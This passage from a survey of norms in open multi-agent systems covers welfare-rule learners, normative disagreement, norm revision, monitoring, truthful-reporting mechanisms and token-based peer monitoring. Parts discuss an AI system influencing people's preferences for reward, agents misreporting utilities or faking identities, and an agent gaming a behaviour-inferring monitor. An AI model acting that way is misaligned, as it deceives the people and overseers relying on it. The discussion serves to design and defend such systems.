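The allotment results are in the published paper, and Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri's full version (2024) adds the results for the capabilities scenario. Each cell gives the average for the ordinary learners, followed by the average for the RAWL·E agents.

| Measure | Allotment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 7.18, 10.82 | 5.81, 7.69 |
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.12, 0.07 |
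| Total well-being | 51.50, 59.80 | 35.25, 37.05 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79, 4.50 | 3.62, 3.98 |
| Length of run in steps | 47.36, 48.19 | 38.07, 40.50 |

The lowest well-being of any agent rose by about half in the allotments and by about a third in the other scenario, and inequality fell in both. Total well-being rose clearly only in the allotments. Differences in the fewest berries eaten by any agent were not statistically significant, and RAWL·E groups survived only slightly longer.

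The agents also learned rules, which Woodgate and colleagues counted as norms once 90% of the group followed them. One was to throw a berry if the agent had high health and a medium number of berries, and a neighbour had low well-being. Another, from the capabilities scenario, was to throw a berry whenever the agent had high health. This rule does not refer to any other agent's interests, so it is an action-restriction norm, even though agents learned it from a reward based on the minimum.

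The experiment shows that rewarding agents for raising the minimum can raise it without lowering the total. It does not show that the minimum works better than the sum, because the ordinary learners followed no welfare rule. Every group also consisted of agents of one design, so the experiment did not test a selfish newcomer, which could accept berries from RAWL·E agents and never throw any back.

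### When agents follow different welfare rules

If several agents can act, a welfare rule works well only if they all use the same one. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky and get nothing unless they choose the same composer:

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

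Bach has the higher sum, 5 against 4, and Stravinsky has the higher minimum, 2 against 1. Both have a product of 4, but choosing between them by tossing a coin that both players can see gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5. If A follows the sum and B follows the minimum, A chooses Bach, B chooses Stravinsky, and both get nothing. This is the worst possible result by either rule, even though neither player is being selfish.

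Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It arises when the game is asymmetric and more than one outcome can be reasonably defended. Players can want different things without disagreeing in this way. If the two good outcomes paid (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial rule would recommend a coin flip between them. Impartial rules can also exclude unreasonable demands. If the choice were between (15, 10) and (1, 11), B would prefer the second outcome, but no impartial rule would choose it.

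In experiments on this problem, agents were trained separately and then paired. One method trained agents to pursue the outcome favoured by a given welfare rule and to punish partners that seemed to be cheating. The other used no explicit welfare rule, but each agent took account of how its partner would learn. Agents from separate training runs usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins. In asymmetric games, agents with a welfare rule did slightly worse when they followed the same rule and much worse when they followed different ones. Agents without an explicit rule also had trouble in the repeated composer game, because separate training runs settled on different outcomes.

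In a lopsided coin game, two players could collect a shared coin together, which gave the highest total payoff but benefited one of them more. The other player could sometimes take a coin of its own instead, which made the payoffs more equal. Some agents tried to maximize the sum of the payoffs, and others the sum minus a penalty for inequality. On a scale where 0 means that cooperation failed and about 1 means the best result by one of these two rules, pairs with the same rule scored 0.82 or 0.95. Pairs with different rules scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player followed which rule.

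The likely reason is that disagreement is harmful only when each agent's rule favours that agent. If the player who gains less from the shared coin cares about inequality, it takes extra coins, and a partner that maximises the sum of payoffs mistakes this for cheating and punishes it. If the rules are reversed, the player who gains less never takes the extra coins, so its partner has no reason to punish it.

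Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare rules instead of one. The agent starts with one rule and picks again at random from the set if its partner seems to be following another. It punishes only behaviour that it classes as cheating rather than as following a different rule. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one player adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player, and making both adaptive raised it to 0.91. In the composer game, coordination failed only when the two players' sets had no rule in common.

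An agent that accepts either rule ends up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only that one. Each designer therefore has a reason to build an agent that accepts only the rule it prefers, but two such agents may get nothing. Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is not specific to their method. Suppose that neither agent could gain by deviating when both follow the same rule. Then, if they follow different rules, neither can get more than the lower of its payoffs under the two rules, which in the composer game is 2 for A and 1 for B. A policy could exceed this limit only by giving up its protection against exploitation.

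The adaptive agents also had advantages that a newcomer to an open system would lack. They knew their partners' rewards, and the researchers had written the list of possible rules for them. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might instead discuss which principle to use.

Experiments with agents built on large language models give some idea of how such discussions might go. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repeat a study in which groups of people had to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew what their own income would be. Both the human and AI groups favoured the highest overall income with a guaranteed floor for the worst-off, and the AI groups chose it more consistently. In the courier's evening, a floor of 5 would rule out the direct route and leave the detour as the best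 option, but a floor of 4 would allow the direct route.

The AI agents' judgements also depended on which language model they used and on the language in which the researchers described their characters. Agents from different developers may therefore apply different welfare rules in an open system, even if nobody programmed a rule into them.

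## What happens when utilities change

The main argument for interaction-based norms is that they adapt to change. It runs as follows:

- The utilities of agents in an open system change.
- A fixed restriction on actions suits some utility profiles and not others.
- A norm that refers to utilities permits different actions when the utilities change, even if nobody rewrites it.
- Such a norm therefore needs less revision than a fixed restriction.

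The conclusion is the most doubtful part, because designers have several ways to make action restrictions adapt as well.

### How utilities change

Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023), in *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, distinguish three kinds of openness: agents enter or leave (agent openness), tasks appear or disappear (task openness), and agents' capabilities, preferences or goals change (type openness). All three can alter the utility profile. If S leaves the building and another agent moves into its office, the profile changes even though no agent's preferences have. A robot in the corridor that was a nuisance may become welcome when a new task has it bringing a delivery. S's preferences may also change.

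There is less experimental work on changing preferences than on arrivals and departures. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, argue that changes in preferences disrupt learning agents, because many learning methods assume that the same behaviour keeps earning the same reward. But in their experiment, where simulated firefighters tackle fires on a small grid, type openness means only that equipment wears out or gets repaired. *PLATO* (2026) lists changing goals and preferences as a form of openness but leaves them for future work. The premise doesn't depend on such changes, though, because agents come and go in any open system and every newcomer brings its own utilities.

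### From morning to afternoon

Suppose a designer looks at the courier's morning payoffs and bans the direct route. R makes the detour, which gives the payoffs (7, 8), the highest total available. In the afternoon R must still make the detour, which now gives (7, 3). The direct route would have given (10, 8), so the ban leaves both agents worse off.

Under the sum rule, R changes its route even though the norm stays the same. The table gives the total payoff of each option and the outcome under the sum rule and under the ban.

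| Time | Direct | Detour | Wait | Sum rule | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 11 | 15 | 12 | Detour (7, 8) | Detour (7, 8) |
| Afternoon | 18 | 10 | 12 | Direct (10, 8) | Detour (7, 3) |
| Evening | 14 | 13 | 12 | Direct (10, 4) | Detour (6, 7) |

Over the day, the sum rule yields 47 and the ban yields 38. Almost all of the difference comes from the afternoon, and in the evening S is better off under the ban.

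A norm that refers to utilities can still produce a poor result. If waiting is the baseline, the strict norm against harm keeps R waiting all day and yields a total of only 36, less than the total under the ban. Some interaction-based norms also contain a number that may need revision. For instance, a designer who has set a fixed attitude may have to raise it when a single payoff changes, as in the two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The sum rule has no such number, but someone still has to put each newcomer's utilities on the common scale.

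The norm also adapts only as fast as R learns about the change. If R still acts on S's morning payoffs in the afternoon, it makes the detour and the outcome is (7, 3), the same as under the ban.

### Conditions in place of utilities

Suppose S dislikes the direct route in the morning because it has an appointment then and needs quiet. The designer could replace the ban with the social law

(direct, S has an appointment),

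which forbids the direct route only while the appointment lasts. R then makes the detour in the morning and goes directly at the other two times, just as under the sum rule. If S moves the appointment to another hour, the prohibition moves with it. An action restriction can therefore follow utilities as well as an interaction-based norm does, provided that they change together with some observable fact and the designer has thought of that fact.

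The law fails when S stops minding the noise, or needs quiet for some other reason, such as a delicate repair. The designer can add an exception for each case, but Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, doubt that such a list could be complete. Their example is the rule that birds can fly, which has exceptions for penguins, injured birds and birds whose feet are set in concrete. People can always think of another exception.

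Even when the designer foresees every kind of change, the number of cases can be a problem. If ten agents have offices along the direct route and each either has an appointment or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible utility profiles. With twenty agents there are more than a million. If each agent had three possible sets of preferences instead of two, ten agents would produce 59,049 profiles.

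The designer doesn't need a separate condition for every profile, because many of them call for the same action. Suppose the direct route is worth 3 more to R than the detour but lowers the utility of each agent with an appointment by 1. The sum rule then requires the detour once four agents have appointments. If the notation has a way to express counts, the designer can write this condition as "at least four agents have appointments". Otherwise, the designer would have to list every group of four, which makes 210 groups for ten agents and 4,845 for twenty. The shorter condition depends on every agent losing the same amount. If the losses differ, the designer has to write an estimate of each agent's loss into the rule, and correct the rule whenever an agent leaves or its preferences change.

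Computers can help write the conditions, though not always quickly. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), it is NP-complete to find even one conditional norm with a deadline that correctly sorts recorded behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable. Finding the smallest change that corrects an existing norm is also NP-complete.

### Revising the rules at run time

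A designer who cannot foresee the changes can arrange for someone to revise the rules while the system is running. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) says revision will probably be essential if a system runs long enough, because its population of agents and its goals gradually change. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) examines two basic kinds of revision, relaxing a norm and strengthening it. For the courier, lifting the ban at noon would be a relaxation.

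Sometimes the designer can automate the switch. In *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016), Huang, Ruan and colleagues proposed dynamic normative systems, which have a memory called the normative state. One function specifies the forbidden actions for each combination of environment state and normative state. Another updates the normative state when the environment changes.

Their example shows why the memory can be necessary. A producer makes one item at a time, and two consumers keep asking for it. Every request should be met eventually. A static system's prohibitions depend only on the current state of the environment, so when both consumers are waiting, it can forbid the producer to serve one of them, forbid it to serve the other, or forbid neither. Under either prohibition, one consumer never gets anything, and without a prohibition the producer might always serve the same one. A dynamic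 system avoids this by recording whose turn it is and passing the turn on after each round.

The extra power requires more computation. In the worst case, the number of normative states grows exponentially. Deciding whether a suitable dynamic system exists is EXPTIME-complete, so any general method needs exponential time on the hardest cases. A dynamic system still consists of action restrictions, since the normative state depends on events and not on what the agents want. It responds to a change in utilities only if the change comes with an event the designer has provided for.

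In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) used information about preferences directly. They simulated cars on a ring road with a speed limit and a fine for breaking it. Cautious cars preferred to drive slowly. Three other types preferred to drive fast and would pay at most 2, 1 or 0 to do so. A supervising program had access to these preferences and tried to keep trips short and limit the number of stationary cars. It could set the fine at 0, 1, 2 or 3 in each of four situations (light or heavy traffic, with or without an obstacle), giving 256 possible combinations.

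The best fines depended on which cars were on the road. When three-quarters of the cars were of the type that would pay 2, a fine of 2 left all of those cars with a reason to speed, but when three-quarters were cautious, it left only about 8% of all cars with one. Allowing some violations was sometimes better than full compliance. With mostly cautious cars and a limit of 3 metres per second, the best settings in light traffic with an obstacle produced a violation rate between 9 and 17%.

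The supervisor learned from traffic data whether its objectives were more likely to be met when cars obeyed the limit. One method then moved the fine to the nearest untried value that should change the violation rate in the right direction. It needed 14.73 steps on average to find a good combination. A second method, which also estimated how far the violation rate had to change, needed 4.98. Three search methods that used none of this information needed 31.48, 36.25 and 209.44 steps.

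These results support the premise that a fixed rule suits only some populations, and suggest that a regulator can find a better rule quickly. But the mix of cars stayed the same within each test, so the regulator never had to respond to a change in preferences. It also detected every violation and knew how much each type would pay. In an open system, that information may be as hard to get as the utilities that an interaction-based norm depends on, although only the regulator needs it, not every agent.

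*Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) again tested the approach in a traffic simulator. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues) later revised the prohibitions themselves, including their deadlines, using records of the system's behaviour.

Cheang, José and Sichman, in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, tested how often a regulator should update a norm. In their simulation, five learning agents took turns to consume a shared resource, up to 1,500 units at a time. After every five turns the resource grew by

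0.3 × R × (1 − R/50,000),

where R was the amount left. Growth is fastest when R is 25,000, but even then it replaces only 3,750 units, half of what five greedy agents can take. A regulator, which was also a learning agent, set a limit on consumption and a fine for exceeding it. Its reward was the agents' total consumption over the period.

Cheang and colleagues tested regulators that could change the norm every 50, 100, 200 or 500 turns, running each version ten times. An episode lasted up to 1,000 turns, so the slowest regulator could act at most twice per episode. With updates every 50 turns, consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode, the highest of the four, but around the 4,000th episode it fell by about a third. Cheang and colleagues suspect that training became unstable. With updates every 200 turns, consumption did not settle at the level of the two faster versions, and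 with updates every 500 turns it never reached that level. In a separate test, consumption settled at a higher level when the fines were harsher.

Frequent updates probably helped both by letting the regulator react before the resource ran out and by giving it more practice, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of slow reactions from those of poor learning. The agents' preferences never changed, since they always wanted to consume more. The regulator responded to the amount of resource left, which it could observe without knowing any agent's utility function.

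A regulator can also revise a norm too often. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, warn that agents may fail to coordinate if norms or values change too quickly. If norms change too slowly, they become outdated, like a vaccination requirement that outlasts a pandemic. They leave the right speed as an open problem, and add that existing methods usually revise a norm because it is ineffective or agents disobey it, rather than because it no longer matches what the members value.

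### Breaking a rule for the sake of its purpose

Bench-Capon and Modgil would leave the rule in place and let agents break it when it defeats its own purpose. They give the example of bollards that keep vehicles out of a park to protect visitors. If a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance. If the park had only a sign, the ambulance driver could see that the sign exists for people's safety and drive past it.

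To reason in this way, an agent needs a set of values, such as safety and progress, ranked by importance. The designer records whether each change of state promotes, demotes or has no effect on each value. The agent uses these records to construct arguments for and against its possible actions. An objection defeats an argument only if the value behind the objection ranks at least as high as the value behind the argument.

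Bench-Capon and Modgil apply this to a British car that must keep left but has a stationary obstacle in its lane. Another car is coming the other way, and both can stop safely. If the first car continues or only slows down, it hits the obstacle. If it stops, it is safe but makes no progress. Moving to the other lane risks a head-on collision unless the oncoming car stops, and mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians. A car that ranks safety above progress will therefore stop. If there is no oncoming car, changing lanes serves both values, so the car should break the rule by changing lanes rather than by mounting the pavement.

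The same reasoning would help the courier in the afternoon. If the ban on the direct route exists to protect S, R can argue that breaking it serves that purpose, since S gets 8 instead of 3. But R has to know that the direct route now suits S, which it would also need to know under the sum rule. Values also differ from utilities. A designer may record that quiet promotes S's comfort, and that record will not change if S comes to prefer company.

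The results depend on how the agent ranks its values. A car that ranks progress above safety might pull out in front of the oncoming car, relying on it to stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest taking rankings from court decisions, or from fables and parables, which were often written to recommend a particular ranking. They accept that a society may find more than one ranking acceptable. In an open system, however, each owner chooses their own agent's ranking, and others may not be able to inspect it. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, instead let a human controller switch an agent from obeying norms to taking more risks, for instance during an urgent rescue. This keeps the decision with a person, who must be available to make it.

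### The price of flexibility

When R's route depends on S's utilities, other agents find it harder to plan around R. Suppose half of R's crossings have the morning payoffs and half the afternoon payoffs. R and S together average 12.5 per crossing under the ban and 16.5 under the sum rule, so flexibility gains them 4 per crossing. Now add another robot, T, which doesn't know S's utilities. T gets 6 from the direct route if R isn't on it, 0 if R is, and 4 from a different route.

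Under the ban, T always takes the direct route and gets 6. Under the sum rule, T would meet R half the time on that route and average only 3, so it takes the other route and gets 4, a loss of 2 per crossing. If robots like T do not get in one another's way, the losses of two of them cancel out what R and S gain, and with three the group does better under the ban. If T knew where R was going, it would average 5, so half of its loss comes from not knowing this and half from R's use of the corridor.

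Including T in the sum would not remove the loss. Once T has decided to take the other route, R's route doesn't affect T, so the sum rule still sends R along the direct route in the afternoon. T's loss results from R's policy over many crossings and doesn't show up in the utilities of any single crossing. R could announce its route in advance, but it would then have to keep to that route even if S's utilities later changed.

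Action restrictions that change over time can also be hard to predict. Huang and colleagues consider a newcomer that must infer the current rules by watching. A producer might serve consumers in a fixed rotation or in the order they asked. If all the consumers keep asking the same producer for the same item, both rules can lead to the same sequence of deliveries, and the newcomer cannot tell them apart however long it watches. It may be able to distinguish them if it can cancel its request and ask again. The system's operator can avoid this problem by publishing the current rules. Publishing the sum rule helps less, because the newcomer would still not know everyone's utilities.

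Flexibility also lets one agent change another's duties just by changing its own preferences. Suppose S comes to dislike traffic, so its afternoon payoff from the direct route falls from 8 to 0. The totals are then 10 for the direct route, 10 for the detour and 12 for waiting. Under the sum rule R must wait, and its payoff drops from 10 to 3, even though its own preferences and the building haven't changed. This can happen without S lying about its utilities. A lower weight on S's payoffs would limit the effect, since with an attitude of 0.5 R would still take the direct route. Under an action restriction, R's duties would stay the same until someone revised the rule, which would give R's owner a chance to object.

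R may also be able to change what S wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that interacting with AI systems can change people's preferences, so methods that treat preferences as fixed may reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not want. An interaction-based norm can create a similar incentive. If R makes so much noise that S moves its appointments out of the building, S has less reason to mind R taking the direct route, and the sum rule may allow R to use it every morning. The designer could tell R to use S's preferences from before the noise began, but R would then ignore any later changes unrelated to the noise.

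## Telling whether the norm was kept

If S's preferences can change R's duties without any visible event, a corridor camera cannot show whether R did its duty. Monitoring an interaction-based norm takes more information than monitoring a ban, and how much more depends on the norm. The table lists what a monitor needs to know besides R's route and the time of day.

| Norm for R | What else the monitor needs |
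|---|---|
| No direct route in the morning | Nothing |
| No harm to S | Whether S prefers the baseline to what it got |
| Harm to S of at most 3 | How much S lost compared with the baseline |
| S must not lose more than R gains | S's loss and R's gain, on a common scale |
| An attitude of 0.5, or the sum rule | Both agents' utilities for every option R had |

The last row includes options that R did not take. Suppose R waits one morning, for a total payoff of 12. R broke the sum rule if the detour was open, since the detour would have given a total of 15. But if a cleaning machine was blocking the detour, R kept the rule, because the only alternative was the direct route, with a total of 11.

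The monitor may also need to know what R believed. Suppose S has its usual afternoon payoffs on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth it has a visitor and its morning payoffs apply. R cannot tell which kind of day it is. The direct route gives an average total of 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 11 = 17.3, against 10.5 for the detour and 12 for waiting. An R that cares about S as much as about itself therefore goes directly every day, and one day in ten S gets only 1. A selfish R would do the same, so S's results, good or bad, are no evidence about R's attitude.

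Damer rejects judging intentions by results for a similar reason. When two agents act at the same time, neither knows what the other will do, so an action can have consequences the agent did not intend.

A designer can avoid the question of what R believed by defining the norm in terms of results, but R will then sometimes break it through bad luck. If the norm is about decisions, R's owner can excuse almost anything by claiming that R did not know. A workable compromise is to judge R by the information it had received or could have asked for, which a message log can show.

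### Inferring an attitude from play

A series of actions may reveal an agent's attitude, though a single action seldom does. Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, estimate an opponent's attitude with a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that predict the observations well. Two agents play a sequence of random games, playing each game only once. Both see the game's payoffs, and after playing, each sees what the other did.

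Each guess, or particle, has three parts: the opponent's attitude, its belief about the observer's attitude, and its method of picking a Nash equilibrium when a game has several. The filter works as follows:

1. Create 400 particles. Draw the attitudes and beliefs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, pick the methods at random, and give every particle the same weight.
2. After a game, use each particle's attitude and belief to construct the game that such an opponent would have solved. Find the equilibrium that its method selects, and note the probability of the action the opponent actually took.
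3. Multiply the particle's weight by that probability.
4. Calculate the effective number of particles, 1/Σw², where the weights w add up to 1. This number is 400 if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single particle has all the weight.
5. If the effective number has fallen below 200, draw a new set of 400. Pick old particles in proportion to their weights, and add some random noise to each copy.

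Without the noise, the filter would end up with many copies of a few early guesses. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.37 times the current spread of the guesses, so it shrinks as they converge. The filter also occasionally switches a copy's method at random, and keeps each copy with the probability that copy gives to the latest action.

In the courier example, if R makes the detour in the morning, every particle with an attitude below 3/7 drops to zero weight, because it predicted the direct route. About 134 of the 400 particles keep any weight, which is few enough to trigger a new draw. Watching R on further mornings adds almost no information, because nearly all the remaining particles predict the detour. To learn whether R's attitude is 0.5 or 0.9, an observer has to see R choose among different payoffs. Damer and Gini's random games provide this variety, and they give each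 agent 16 actions, so every choice is evidence against 15 alternatives.

In Damer's tests against an opponent with a fixed attitude and belief, the filter estimated both with little error. But it could not predict every action, because agents that are not fully cooperative often choose at random between several actions.

Damer and Gini then tested opponents that changed, including some that drifted a little after every game. Even when the drift had a standard deviation of 0.5, half the distance between indifference and full concern, the predictions were as good as naming the right action out of 16 about 55% of the time. Payoffs also stayed high.

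Sudden changes did more damage than gradual drift. Other opponents had a fixed probability, in each game, of drawing an entirely new attitude and belief, as if a different agent had taken their place without notice. Above 5%, the filter could learn nothing; at 25%, for example, a new opponent arrived every four games on average. When opponents both drifted and changed suddenly, predictions were poor, but the observer still earned more than if it had not tried to learn. In an open system where a new agent can take over an old one's identity, a record of past behaviour may therefore be worthless unless replacements are rare.

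Damer and Gini's agent uses its estimate of the opponent's attitude to decide how generous to be. It sets its own attitude 0.1 higher than the estimate, within the range from 0 to 1. Two such agents raise each other's attitudes until both cooperate fully, while the agent's attitude toward an indifferent opponent is only about 0.1. A wrong estimate does this agent little harm. A monitor needs a more reliable estimate before it accuses an agent of breaking a norm, and it may have to observe many more games to get one.

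The method also assumes that the observer knows the payoffs. Suppose R takes the direct route in the morning, and the monitor concludes that its attitude is below 3/7. But perhaps R's battery was low, and the detour was worth only 2 to it instead of 7. R would then have gone directly even with an attitude of 0.6, because the direct route scores 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 10.6, compared with 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 for the detour and 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.4 for waiting. The monitor would have underestimated R's concern for others because it overestimated what the detour was worth to R. Damer suggests that the filter could estimate how an agent values different goods instead of estimating its attitude and belief. Estimating values and attitude together would be harder, since the same action often fits several combinations.

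The filter also cannot identify a strategy that isn't among its guesses. An agent that knows how the filter works can exploit it by being generous when little is at stake and selfish when a lot is.

### Judging by consequences

Sometimes an agent cannot see what the other one does. For such cases, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer proposed *consequentialist conditional cooperation*, in which an agent looks only at its own past rewards. It cooperates as long as they are about as high as it would expect with a cooperative partner, and stops when they fall too low.

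S could judge R in the same way. If R follows the sum rule, S gets 8 in the morning, 8 in the afternoon and 4 in the evening, an average of 6.67. If R is selfish, S gets 1, 8 and 4, an average of 4.33. S can set a threshold halfway between these averages, at 5.5, and treat R as compliant while S's own average is above it. S does not need to see R's route or know R's payoffs, beliefs or alternatives on any particular day.

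The drawback is that S needs many observations. Suppose each crossing is equally likely to be in the morning, afternoon or evening, and S does not adjust for the time. After three crossings, a compliant R has a 26% chance of falling below the threshold, which happens if at least two of them were in the evening. A selfish R has the same chance of passing. After 30 crossings, a compliant R has less than a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, and a selfish R has a 1–2% chance of passing.

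More observations do not help if something other than R's behaviour has changed. If R's deliveries move to the evening, S's average falls to 4 even though R still keeps the sum rule. The same happens if a third robot starts making noise outside S's office. S also needs a fairly good model of the building to work out what a compliant R would give it. Peysakhovich and Lerer themselves discuss the limits of relying on consequences alone and the need to understand the intentions behind an action.

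The threshold also applies to R's conduct as a whole, so it cannot establish that R broke the norm on a particular occasion. A regulator would probably have to show that before imposing a fine. Only S can see S's rewards, so anyone else who wants to use this evidence has to ask S for it.

### Asking agents for their utilities

An agent that knows how others will use the utility it reports has a reason to lie. In the evening, the sum rule requires the direct route, because the true totals are 14 for that route, 13 for the detour and 12 for waiting. Suppose S reports a utility of 1 instead of 4 for the direct route. The reported totals are now 11, 13 and 12, so R must take the detour. S gets 7 instead of 4, R gets 6 instead of 10, and the true total falls from 14 to 13.

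S can do even better by also reporting 4 instead of 7 for the detour. The reported totals become 11, 10 and 12, so R has to wait and S gets 9. A monitor that compares R's choice with the reports will find nothing wrong in either case, because R did what the norm required given those reports.

Mechanism design is the part of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired result. Its standard remedy for this problem is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each agent for the loss that its report causes to the others. Without S's report, R would take the direct route and get 10. S therefore has to pay the difference between 10 and what R actually gets:

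| Evening | S's utility | S's charge | S's net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Detour | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Wait | 9 | 7 | 2 |

S's net utility is always the true total minus 10, so S does best when R picks the option with the highest true total, which an honest report achieves. R has to report its utilities too, and pays for S's loss in the same way. S would get 9 if R had no say, so R pays 5 for the direct route and keeps 5, more than it would from the detour (4) or from waiting (3). Neither agent can gain by lying, whatever the other reports.

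This remedy works only if the agents can pay in something whose value can be measured on the same scale as their utilities, and many robots have no money. Without payments, a general solution is unlikely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule without randomisation can select any of three or more outcomes, and agents may rank the outcomes in any way, honesty is always best for every agent only if one agent dictates the result.

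The charges also have to go to somebody else. If S received the 5 that R pays in the evening, S could increase its income by exaggerating its loss. R and S therefore have 9 between them after the charge, although their utilities add up to 14. The building's operator could keep the money, but R and S might then prefer no norm.

The argument works for a sum, and with adjusted charges for a weighted sum, because the payments give each agent an incentive to maximise the same quantity as the rule. It fails for the minimum, because no agent's net utility then matches that quantity.

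False identities are a particular danger in open systems. Suppose S registers a second agent, and both report a utility of 10 if R waits and 0 otherwise. The reported totals are 10 for the direct route, 6 for the detour and 23 for waiting. If either report were missing, waiting would still win with 13. Neither report changes the outcome by itself, so S gets its favourite outcome and neither agent pays anything. The mechanism therefore needs a way to check that each participant is a separate agent.

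### Paying agents to monitor one another

Even when evidence is available, somebody has to examine it, and checking everything may cost the operator too much. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which the agents do the checking in return for scrip, virtual money with no use outside the system. On the website, the scrip is the tokens that agents pay to post and earn by finding bad posts. The scheme doesn't rely on fines, which an agent could escape by rejoining under another name.

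In the version where agents break the norms only by accident, each post is bad with probability b. A volunteer who checks a post earns 1/b tokens if the post is bad and nothing if it is good. If b is 0.2, the volunteer earns 5 tokens for one post in five on average, or one token per check, the same as the price of a post.

The poster's token goes to a random agent, and another random agent with enough tokens pays the successful checker, so the total number of tokens stays the same. If a central bank made the payments instead, a run of good or bad luck would leave too many or too few tokens in circulation. Hardly anyone would need to earn more by checking if there were too many, and agents could not afford to post if there were too few.

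Each agent volunteers to check whenever it has fewer than k tokens. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, this strategy is an ε-Nash equilibrium for some k. In that equilibrium, somebody checks every post and no bad post appears. The operator can increase the agents' welfare by putting more tokens into circulation, because an agent is then less likely to have none when it wants to post. But once the average number of tokens per agent reaches k, nobody volunteers and the system breaks down.

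Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the norms on purpose. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Checkers would then earn nothing and stop checking, which would make bad posts profitable again.

The remedy is to leave some posts unchecked. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth κ if it appears. If the system checks a post with probability 1 − 1/κ, a bad post is worth κ × 1/κ = 1 on average, the same as a good one. The designer then picks a small target β* for the fraction of bad submissions and pays 1/β* tokens for finding one. If the actual fraction is β, the system checks with probability

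1 − β*/(βκ).

For example, let κ be 2 and β* be 0.05. Checkers earn 20 tokens for each bad post, and the system checks half of all posts when 5% of them are bad. If the fraction of bad posts rises to 10%, the system checks three-quarters of all posts. A bad post is then worth only 0.5 on average, so agents submit fewer bad posts. The designer can make β* as small as they like, but not zero.

The scheme is designed for agents that come and go. A newcomer starts with no tokens and has to earn or receive one before it can post, so nobody gains by spending their tokens, leaving and joining again. If the number of agents changes a lot, the system multiplies everyone's tokens by a common factor to restore the right average. Groups of agents might also agree to overlook one another's bad posts. The system picks checkers at random from many volunteers, so a small group rarely gets to check its own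 members. Against a larger group, the system can require two or three checkers to agree.

The proofs apply to large populations, but simulations suggest that 1,000 agents are enough. Starting from a very uneven distribution of tokens, a system with b = 0.2 and k = 5 came close to its long-run distribution after about five rounds per agent. With 100 agents, the distribution deviated about ten times as much from the predicted one, which Alechina and colleagues think may still be tolerable.

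These results assume that a check always finds a violation if there is one, and that the checker can then prove it to everyone with almost no effort, for instance by pointing to the abusive sentence. Requiring this proof stops checkers from inventing violations to earn tokens. The scheme covers only norms that forbid single actions or states.

### Committees in place of proof

On a site such as Wikipedia, people may honestly disagree about whether an article is balanced, so there may be no conclusive evidence that the norm was broken. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, therefore replace the single checker with a committee that decides by majority vote. They assume that each member judges wrongly with the same small probability. If this is 10%, a committee of ten makes the wrong decision less than 0.05% of the time. Starting with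 five members and adding five more only if fewer than four agree keeps the error just as low, and needs fewer than 5.5 members on average. The committee's size is limited because the combined cost of checking must stay below the value of a post.

Nobody can prove which verdict was right, so each member's pay depends on how their vote compares with the committee's, a technique known as peer prediction. A member who votes with a majority for "acceptable" gets nothing, one who votes with a majority for "unacceptable" earns tokens, and one who disagrees with the committee pays a token. The amounts are set so that, on average, members lose tokens by voting without looking and gain them by checking honestly.

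Honest checking is an equilibrium under these rules, but so is always voting "acceptable", since each member then agrees with the rest without doing any work. Alechina and colleagues expect the committee to check honestly in practice because most members of such a community want its standards upheld. If the committee is accurate enough, this scheme can deter deliberate violations while still checking every post, which the scheme for provable violations cannot do.

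### When the violation is a loss of utility

The token economy itself would also work for the courier's norm, because it doesn't depend on what the norm says. R could pay a token for each crossing, random volunteers could check crossings, and newcomers could start with nothing.

The first problem is proving a violation. If R lowers S's utility by 8 units, a checker has nothing like an abusive sentence to show others as proof. S can complain, but S may be lying, and a checker that earns tokens for every violation has an incentive to accept the complaint.

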